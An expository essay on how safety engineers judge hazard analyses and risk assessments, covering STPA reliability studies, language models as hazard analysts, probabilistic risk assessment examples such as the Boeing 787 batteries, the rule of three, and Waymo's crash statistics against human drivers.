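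Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) report a less favourable result in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, which compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. The participants who used STPA identified the most risks, but the validity of all three methods was only weak to moderate and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so a longer list of risks is not necessarily more accurate.

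The people who write a benchmark can miss real hazards, and an analyst who finds one of these is counted as raising a false alarm. Even the handbook's examples have similar gaps. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had a language model check which hazards lead to which losses, some of its apparent errors were links that the handbook should have included, such as the one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to "a patient or nonpatient".

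Comparing a method's results with accident reports is a harder test. Caseley describes work by Suokas, who defined a method's validity as the share of the hazards in accident reports that its users had identified. For HAZOP, the share was 71 per cent. Few new systems have had enough accidents to use this measure, and Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may not cause an accident before a system is retired.

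### Whether two teams agree

Without a true list to compare against, researchers can still test whether different analysts produce the same list. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) leaves that test, with several analysts working independently, to future research. But it identifies the control structure as a likely source of disagreement, because it depends on the analyst's perspective and affects the rest of the analysis.

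Hulme and colleagues had the same people apply each method on two occasions and compared the results. Reliability was again weak to moderate. Two separate teams would probably agree even less, because they would differ in their knowledge and assumptions as well as in what they happened to think of that day.

Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to compare two teams on a real project, though the teams used HAZOP, checklists and past experience instead of STPA. Two contractors were competing to supply the same equipment to the British defence ministry. They worked from the same requirements and safety standard, had staff of similar competence and spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety work. Independent auditors matched up their hazards twice:

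| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Found by both | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, including optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| Midpoint, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End of the phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

At the midpoint, the teams shared only 34 to 39 per cent of the hazards that either had found. Some of the differences came from their different designs, but others looked like omissions. For example, only one team listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. By the end they shared 76 per cent. A different auditor did the second comparison, so more generous matching may explain part of the increase. An auditor has to judge, for instance, whether "human error" in one list is equivalent to three entries in the other about stress, training and manuals.

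The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. If the teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards and have *N*₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate the total number of hazards. If the second team found a certain fraction of the first team's hazards, it probably found the same fraction of all hazards. By the end of the phase, one team had found 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common, so the estimated total was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. The teams had found 46 between them, so they appeared to have missed only one.

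This formula works only if the teams' discoveries are independent and all hazards are about equally easy to find, which is usually not the case. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards, which both teams find, and 50 obscure ones, of which each team finds a different five. Each team then has 55 hazards, with 50 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 61 instead of the actual 100. Two teams with the same training and blind spots can agree on almost every hazard they find and still miss nearly half of the total.

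Analysts who identify the same hazards can also disagree about how severe they are. The contractors gave the same severity grade to 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified. For two others, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as more toxic materials in one design.

Defenders of STPA can reply that no method removes judgement, and that STPA at least leaves a record of where analysts used it. In the train door example, a team that read the hazards literally would find ten hazardous cases instead of seven, with the extra three all in emergencies. The two teams would agree on 13 of the 16 cases, and a reviewer could look directly at the other three and ask how passengers are supposed to escape. This disagreement would be much harder to find by comparing two brainstormed lists.

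The reply holds for judgements that appear in the table, but not for a variable that neither team thought of, because the table then has no cell for a reviewer to question. It also means that repeatability depends on review, since someone has to compare the analyses and settle the differences before the result is stable enough to use.

More structure may help the teams agree in the first place. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that the newer procedure, with four classes of scenario, is more rigorous and repeatable. An earlier set of MIT slides, *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, adds that results depend less on who does the analysis. Both teams would certainly end up with the same headings, but they may well list different causes under them if they consult different experts. In Thomas's example from a real project, getting the causes from experts on the system took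 less than 15 minutes. For projects that need more rigour, the procedure includes a generic model of a controller, with prompts about its responsibilities, beliefs and decision rules.

### Language models as analysts

Running a second or third human team is expensive, which is one reason so few studies have done it. A language model can produce another analysis in minutes. Since 2023 several groups have tried this, mostly for identifying unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, the two steps that produce the longest lists.

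*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) introduced a scoring scheme that later work has reused. Reviewers sorted a language model's output into "correct and useful", "correct but not useful" and "incorrect". They measured their agreement only after discussing the cases, so the figure does not show how often they would have agreed independently. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, less than half of the output was correct. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on a car's automatic emergency brakes and found the results unreliable without human help. One set-up gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the system and the method.

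Later systems gave the language model more guidance. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) had the model go through a checklist of ways a command can be unsafe, and left practitioners to decide which results to act on. They found the model effective at exploring possibilities systematically, but did not score its output on a large scale.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

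These scores are much better than in 2023, but the second is questionable because the researchers had left hazards from other systems in the prompt, including a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were linked to such hazards, and the annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers defend this by correctly pointing out that a scenario need not belong to a particular unsafe control action, but a satellite's communication error does not help an engineer design aircraft brakes. If those 22 were not counted as correct and useful, the score would be 27 out of 50.

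Even a fair score of this kind measures only how much of the output is good. The researchers fixed the length of the lists at 50 and did not measure what the lists left out. Newer models may well write better scenarios, but the score would still not measure what they omit. The handbook's worked examples may also have been in the tested model's training data.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to use software to make the analysis complete. Their program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type by accident. However, models also propose the controllers and commands from a written description, and any they leave out at that stage never get a slot.

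The researchers used five AI models to analyse emergency brakes for cars, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The counts varied little when they reran four of the models with different random seeds. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation was at most 12 per cent of the mean.

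Rerunning one model changed the count little, but the fourfold difference between models shows that a stable count does not mean the analysis is nearly complete. A model could give repeatable results while omitting the same controller every time. A higher count does not establish completeness either, because the extra items could be real hazards, trivial variations or errors, and Tetteh and colleagues had no analysis by human experts to compare them with. A stable count also does not show that each run found the same items, since two lists of 100 can have nothing in common.

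The wording of the input affected the count too. In another test, the program analysed a description of itself at three lengths, with the same components each time. The 66-word version led to 60 unsafe control actions, the 227-word version to 48 and the 490-word version to 80.

Measuring agreement between models raises the same difficulty the auditors faced with the two contractors. An early version of the program compared items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The current version compares the words in each item. Comparing meanings instead gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points higher for the same analyses. Any reported percentage of agreement therefore needs to specify how items were matched.

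Tetteh and colleagues suggest showing engineers the disagreements between models instead of averaging them out. Work on one of the methods that Hulme's group compared with STPA gives some support for combining analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found high validity when they pooled the participants' results. Pooling models is cheaper than pooling people, but models trained on much the same text may miss the same hazards, and an engineer still has to check whether each item that only one model listed is a real hazard.

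## How probabilistic risk assessment produces a number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some industries call quantitative risk assessment, estimates how often a loss will occur by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Regulators can compare the result with a limit. The lists that STPA produces, and the counts taken from them, do not provide such an estimate. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) traces one of PRA's main tools, the fault tree, to the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747 in the 1960s. Nuclear engineers took up probabilistic methods at about the same time.

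### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose a chemical reactor needs constant cooling, and its normal cooling system stops about once in ten years. Two backup pumps should then start, and either one is enough. If neither works, the operators can still prevent an explosion by draining the reactor into a safe tank, but they fail one time in ten.

An **event tree** follows this sequence forwards. It starts with an initiating event, here the loss of normal cooling, and splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. Only one path ends in an explosion. Analysts calculate the explosion's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along that path.

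A **fault tree** works backwards from a single unwanted event, called the top event. For the top event "backup cooling fails", analysts ask what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, until they reach *basic events* for which they have data, such as a pump failing to start. Two kinds of gate connect the events:

- The event above an **AND gate** occurs only if all the events below it occur. If those events are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities.
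- The event above an **OR gate** occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. If those events are rare, its probability is close to their sum.

In this plant, both pumps draw water through the same valve. Backup cooling therefore fails if pump A and pump B both fail, or if the valve sticks. Each of these is a **minimal cut set**, a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. A stuck valve and a broken pump A would also stop the cooling, but that combination is not minimal because the stuck valve alone is enough.

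The frequency of explosions is then approximately

*F* = *f* × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + …) × *P*(operators fail),

where *f* is the frequency of the initiating event and each numbered *P* is the probability of one minimal cut set. The sum is slightly too high because it counts cases where two cut sets occur together twice. For a whole plant, analysts repeat the calculation for every initiating event and every path that ends in a loss, and add up the results.

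If each pump fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the valve sticks one time in 100,000, backup cooling fails 11 times in a million. The frequency of explosions is 0.1 × 0.000011 × 0.1 per year, or about one every nine million years.

### Failures with a shared cause

Two pumps of the same model may both fail because they have the same faulty seal, or because the same technician assembled them wrongly. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The beta-factor model, a simple way to account for it, assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump. If the share is 5 per cent, both pumps fail from a shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. This makes the pair about fifty times more likely to fail than if the pumps failed independently.

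| Minimal cut set | If all failures are independent | If 5% of pump failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail separately | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Both pumps fail from a shared cause | – | 0.00005 |
| The valve sticks | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| **Backup cooling fails** | **0.000011** | **0.000061** |

The estimated frequency of explosions rises to one in 1.6 million years. A third pump of the same model would hardly lower it, because the shared cause would probably disable that pump too.

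Analysts sometimes wrongly assume that failures are independent. The lowest probability Rae and colleagues had come across in practice was 10⁻⁷², for the failure of a mechanical containment system. Its analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. If each bolt had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, multiplying the twelve probabilities would give the same figure. Rae and colleagues also cite a review of 609 reports on aircraft accidents and incidents, which confirmed common-cause failures in 11 per cent of them.

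Jack Crawford, who had worked on weapons safety in Britain and Australia for 17 years, attacked PRA more generally in a 2001 article, *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* He thought beta factors moved the numbers in the right direction but were arbitrary. Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), two American consultants and a NASA manager, replied in *From Our Readers* that analysts estimate beta factors from actual cases of dependent failure, which the US nuclear regulator collects. This is a good answer for pumps that have run for decades in similar plants, but new types of equipment have few such cases, and the result can depend heavily on the factor. In the example, lowering it from 5 to 2.5 per cent cuts the calculated frequency of explosions by about 40 per cent.

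### Causes missing from the model

A PRA covers only the events that its analysts have thought of. Crawford describes weapon designers who predicted that an electromechanical device would have about nine mechanical failures in a billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failed before they had run for a total of one hour. They failed in different ways, neither of which the analysis had considered.

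Design errors are harder to include because they can cause an accident without any component failing. The Ariane 5 rocket had an estimated 98.5 per cent chance of success before its first flight in 1996, but it exploded about 40 seconds after launch. The inquiry did not report that any component had deviated from its design, and Crawford concludes that the true chance of success was zero.

Vesely and colleagues are right to object that nobody can draw statistical conclusions from one failure, since a rocket with a 98.5 per cent chance of success will sometimes crash. But one accident is enough to show that an estimate left out a cause, and the inquiry identified causes that were missing from this one.

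They also reply that PRA can cover systems that run but do not do their job, such as a spray that fails to wash radioactive particles out of the air. Many nuclear assessments model steam getting into pumps, or a valve having to close against the pressure of an accident. However, engineers already knew about these effects, unlike the error in the Mars lander's software.

Crawford suspects that random hardware failures cause few accidents. A booklet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive described 34 control system failures and attributed none to random hardware failure. Crawford acknowledges that this may be partly because engineers have used PRA to find and reduce the risk of such failures.

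The model includes only some human decisions. Analysts can estimate how often operators will fail to drain the reactor, but Crawford argues that PRA leaves out management, which may matter more. Vesely and colleagues answer that failure rates from the plant itself already reflect how well it is run. This works while management stays the same. If managers cut maintenance and training, as at Bhopal, they may make the pumps, the valve and the operators less reliable at the same time. In the example, doubling each of those failure probabilities would make explosions about four times as frequent, even if normal cooling stopped no more often.

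An assessment describes a plant at one time, and the plant changes. Vesely and colleagues say that using a PRA after its assumptions have become invalid is a fault of the user, not the method, and that the US nuclear regulator checks whether those assumptions still hold. This is a fair defence, but it means every result depends on the assumptions behind it. Rae and colleagues give the example of an analyst who reports an accident risk of 1 in 100 million a year *if* the failure rates hold and the model is correct, but the audience may remember only the number.

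### One ammonia store, seven teams

A European project that ran from 1998 to 2001 tested how much the result of a risk assessment depends on who does it. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, had seven teams from different countries and institutions assess the same ammonia store. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 listed accidents would happen, though one gave no figure for two of them. Depending on the accident, the highest estimate was between 12 and about 25,000 times the lowest.

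Some of the disagreement was an artefact of the exercise. The teams had visited the site only once, and they made different assumptions about such things as the length of a pipe or how often it was in use. The organisers therefore fixed these details and had the teams recalculate. The ratios between the highest and lowest estimates changed as follows for four of the accidents:

| Accident | Ratio at first | Ratio with shared assumptions |
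|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm. But their figures show a 3,100-fold spread for the truck's tank, for which one team had raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

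The outlier for the truck arm came from a team that was more thorough than the others. It split the event into mechanical rupture, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a faulty connection. Generic data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses dominated the result. The other estimates were closer together partly because those teams had left these causes out.

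The teams also disagreed about consequences. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner who relied on a single team could have allowed housing far too close to the tank or left a lot of land empty unnecessarily.

The teams agreed more about which accidents were likely. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four ranked the ship arm as the most likely, but another team's original estimates put the ship arm seventh.

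The seventh team did not estimate probabilities. It counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and its ranking was almost the reverse of the other teams'. It put the truck's tank among the likeliest accidents and the ship arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to counting barriers without considering how strong each one is. Even poor probability estimates can therefore add information about barrier strength that a simple count lacks.

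Rae and colleagues cite this and similar exercises as strong evidence that PRA is not accurate enough for its total to be compared with a limit. The exercises directly test only whether estimates agree, but estimates that disagree widely cannot all be accurate. If two estimates of the same frequency differ 14,000-fold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 120 or more.

An inaccurate total can still show whether a risk exceeds a limit if the margin is large enough. All six teams put the store above the Dutch limit for accidents that kill many people, using invented population figures that exaggerated the number of people nearby. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, and the limit was 10.

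### The batteries of the Boeing 787

Boeing designed the 787 expecting it to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Each aircraft has two of the batteries discussed here, and each battery has eight cells. If a cell overheats, it can vent smoke and flammable liquid, and its heat can make the cells next to it overheat too.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this risk. GS Yuasa, the Japanese battery maker, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From this record, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

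A record without failures can support a low estimate of the failure rate. If no failure has occurred in *T* hours, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record is about 3/*T*, because at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For example, 14,000 cells running constantly without a failure would accumulate enough hours in about four years to support a rate of one failure per 10 million flight hours for an aircraft with 16 cells.

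But this holds only if cells in aircraft fail at the same rate as cells in industrial equipment. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing operating conditions in the two settings, and more years of industrial data would not have provided that comparison.

Boeing also assumed that an overheating cell would not make neighbouring cells overheat. It based this on a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell. That cell vented smoke, but the others did not. However, the test used an early version of the battery at an ordinary temperature, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. When investigators repeated the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, all the cells overheated. Because Boeing had ruled out overheating spreading between cells, its safety assessment did not analyse whether a short circuit in one cell could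 destroy the whole battery.

In January 2013, two batteries failed within days of each other, one in Boston and one in Japan. The 787 fleet had flown only 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number of events was 52,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.0052. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of two or more is

1 − *e*^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1.4 in 100,000.

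This calculation is somewhat unfair to Boeing because it stops counting just after the second event. But the Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, which is at least 120 times the estimated rate. The board called the calculation behind that estimate "probably inappropriate".

The events may also have shared a cause. The aircraft involved were based in Tokyo, which had the coldest winters of any 787 base, and the NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and debris in the cells. If they did share a cause, two failures close together would be less surprising, but the fleet's average failure rate would have been a poor estimate of the risk on a particular aircraft.

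PRA should handle a failing battery cell well, because it is a component failure and there are many similar components to learn from. The assessment went wrong because Boeing borrowed data without checking that the data applied, and left out the worst outcome.

Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft, so that even losing a whole battery should not endanger the aircraft. This remedy did not depend on a better estimate of the rate. Draft guidance that Boeing had used during certification already recommended extra caution in the analysis or the design when a critical assumption cannot be fully justified.

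### A wrong number and a useful model

Defenders of PRA say that critics focus too much on single numbers. Vesely and colleagues consider a PRA inadequate if it reports only one value. They want a PRA to give a range, which in a good assessment often spans a factor of ten or more, and to identify which uncertainties matter most. On this view, PRA is a disciplined way for analysts to state how much they know.

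However, the ranges can also be too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. In the ammonia exercise, the estimates for 10 of the 11 accidents still differed more than tenfold after the teams had agreed on common assumptions. A range usually covers uncertainty about the events in the model, but allowing for events that nobody included is much harder.

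The stronger defence, from Vesely and colleagues, is that the relative importance of different causes is usually less uncertain than the total. In the pump example, if the pumps fail ten times as often as the analysts thought, the estimate for explosions is about ten times too low. But shared causes are still the largest contributor, and buying pumps of two different designs is still better than adding a third identical one.

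The ranking can be wrong. If only 0.5 per cent of pump failures have a shared cause, rather than 5 per cent, the valve moves to the top. If an unlisted fault in the control software stops both pumps, it does not appear in the ranking, however common it is.

Engineers can therefore have some confidence in a PRA model for one decision and very little in the same model for another. STPA gave a railway no basis for choosing between a better fire detector and a fireproof door motor. A PRA of the two options could help, especially if both estimates contain the same errors, because those errors partly cancel out when the estimates are compared.

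Comparing an estimate with a limit leaves much less room for error. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million flight hours and has an estimated rate of 0.8 per million. The assessment can show that the system meets the limit only if the true rate exceeds the estimate by less than a quarter of the estimate.

Nuclear power provides most of the evidence for PRA's practical value. Vesely and colleagues, who defend PRA, report that nuclear analysts use it to find important shared causes of failure and look for ways to protect against them. They add that predictions are generally consistent with experience when analysts compare the same kinds of event, including near-accidents, which are common enough for statistics. Crawford found one study, by the British company AEA Technology, that reported a reasonably good match between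 the predicted and observed reliability of nuclear plant equipment. Accidents, however, are much harder to predict than equipment failures.

Rae and colleagues believe that PRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they found no controlled test of whether it improves safety more than a similar analysis without numbers. Engineers who spend months tracing how a plant could fail may learn most of what they need before they enter any probabilities. Crawford would keep the method for comparing and improving designs, and drop only the claim that its results are probabilities.

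### Grading an assessment

Defenders often blame poor results on poor practice, which helps only if reviewers can recognise a poor assessment before an accident. Rae and colleagues propose a scale for this purpose, based on published criticisms, reviews of real assessments and their own experience:

| Level | Meaning | Examples of flaws at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Reviewers cannot tell how the analysts reached the result | Missing sources, scope or methods |
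| 2. Invalid | Flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | Omitted software, human actions or outcomes; an assumption that designed behaviour is safe |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Flaws are about as large as the uncertainty under study | Old data of doubtful relevance; false independence |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree | Disputed data; gaps in scientific knowledge |

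An assessment reaches a level only when it has none of the flaws in the levels below. The level above the fourth is an ideal that no real assessment can reach. The 787 battery assessment was at level 2 because it left out the spread of overheating from cell to cell. Including this would have raised the assessment only to level 3, because of the industrial failure data it used.

Reviewers can use the scale to look for specific flaws, but they can't convert a level into a margin of error. Rae and colleagues expect level 3 flaws to distort a result without dominating it, yet false independence, a level 3 flaw, dominated the result in their own example of the twelve bolts. They assigned the flaws to levels by judgement and describe the scheme as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

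Probabilistic risk assessment also depends on reviewers who are willing and able to question what they read. Boeing's representatives and the US aviation regulator's engineers both reviewed the 787 assessment, but neither group noticed that its critical assumptions lacked proper support.

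## What accident records can show

A risk assessment predicts how often losses will occur, but once a system is in service, people can count them. The most direct measure of safety is the number of losses divided by *exposure*, the amount of use in which they could have happened, such as flight hours or miles driven. This measure is on a ratio scale and includes losses from every cause, even those that no analyst thought of. Its drawback is that losses in the safest systems are so rare that these systems will never be used enough to measure the rate reliably.

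Accident rates also depend on the unit of exposure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that dangerous failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. An airline that switched to longer flights would look safer per hour even if each flight were as dangerous as before.

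### The rule of three

The bound of 3/*T* for the 787's battery cells comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system has gone through *n* independent trials without a loss, and each trial had the same unknown probability *p* of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

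Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The **rule of three** states that after *n* flights without a loss, the upper bound on the probability of a loss per flight is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such flights, the probability could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It may be far lower, but 1,000 flights are too few to show that. The rule also works for hours or miles if losses occur at a constant rate. A single loss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

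A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system running day and night. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. This implies that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so confirming the rate would require 30 such fleets to complete their service without a failure.

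### Why testing cannot settle the matter for software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether anything could shorten the wait for a failure when testing highly reliable software. If the software fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies being tested at once.

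One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears, track how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend with a *reliability growth model*. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

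Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared weakness instead made them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. John Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

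Littlewood and Strigini asked what other evidence could add. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as data come in. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. Engineers would therefore have to run it for a billion hours without failure before they could say it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

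A good development process justifies only slightly more initial confidence in a system. If a process has produced ten systems that all met their target, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one will also meet it is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent chance of missing the target is very large beside a target of one in a billion, and few developers could show that the first ten systems had met theirs. Formal proof has a different limit, because it can show that software matches its written description, as the Mars lander's software did, but not that the description is right.

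Despite these results, engineers can still test modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test for that failure rate with 30,000 demands, and they can add separate safety mechanisms so that the plant does not depend on the software alone.

### From RAND's calculation to 271 million miles

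Cars are a more promising case because human drivers crash often and a large fleet covers many miles. In 2013, road accidents killed 32,719 people in the United States, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match that rate. The rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

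Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at human drivers' death rate. The most experienced developer had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes of all kinds instead, since driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags to keep crashes from becoming fatal. According to RAND's graph, that would take only about a million miles.

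By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages and do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
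|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent (68 to 89 per cent).

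### Disputes about the human baseline

The intervals allow for chance but not for the choice of which crashes to count. Waymo has had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, they judged 25 as "yes" and 39 as "maybe", and counted both groups. Waymo's crash rate would be 88 per cent lower than the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 83 per cent higher if they had counted all 372.

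Waymo's employees write the descriptions, which adds another source of error. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify reports from all driverless operators. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the text. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same text.

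Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles had 35 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog (2026), a news site critical of car traffic, suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the difference. The IIHS figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53 per cent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29 per cent in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

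Even for injuries, estimates of the human baseline differ widely. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky, while IIHS does neither. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS baseline is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes injuries that nobody reported to the police, but the comparison still shows a reduction of 47 per cent. The existence of a reduction is therefore much more certain than its size.

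Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries between driverless and human-driven cars. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers and 28 per cent of driverless crashes, but the driverless figure rises to 44 per cent when the car had passengers. On these figures, empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap between the 28 and 66 per cent rates. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good argument against the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

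Critics also object to the average driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating that average does not make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

The precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of events. With 183 injury crashes, the true rate is probably within about 15 per cent of the observed one. With three serious crashes, it could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate. Waymo can still show a large improvement in serious crashes because 58 would be expected at the human benchmark rate.

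Fatal crashes are even rarer. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo had none, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

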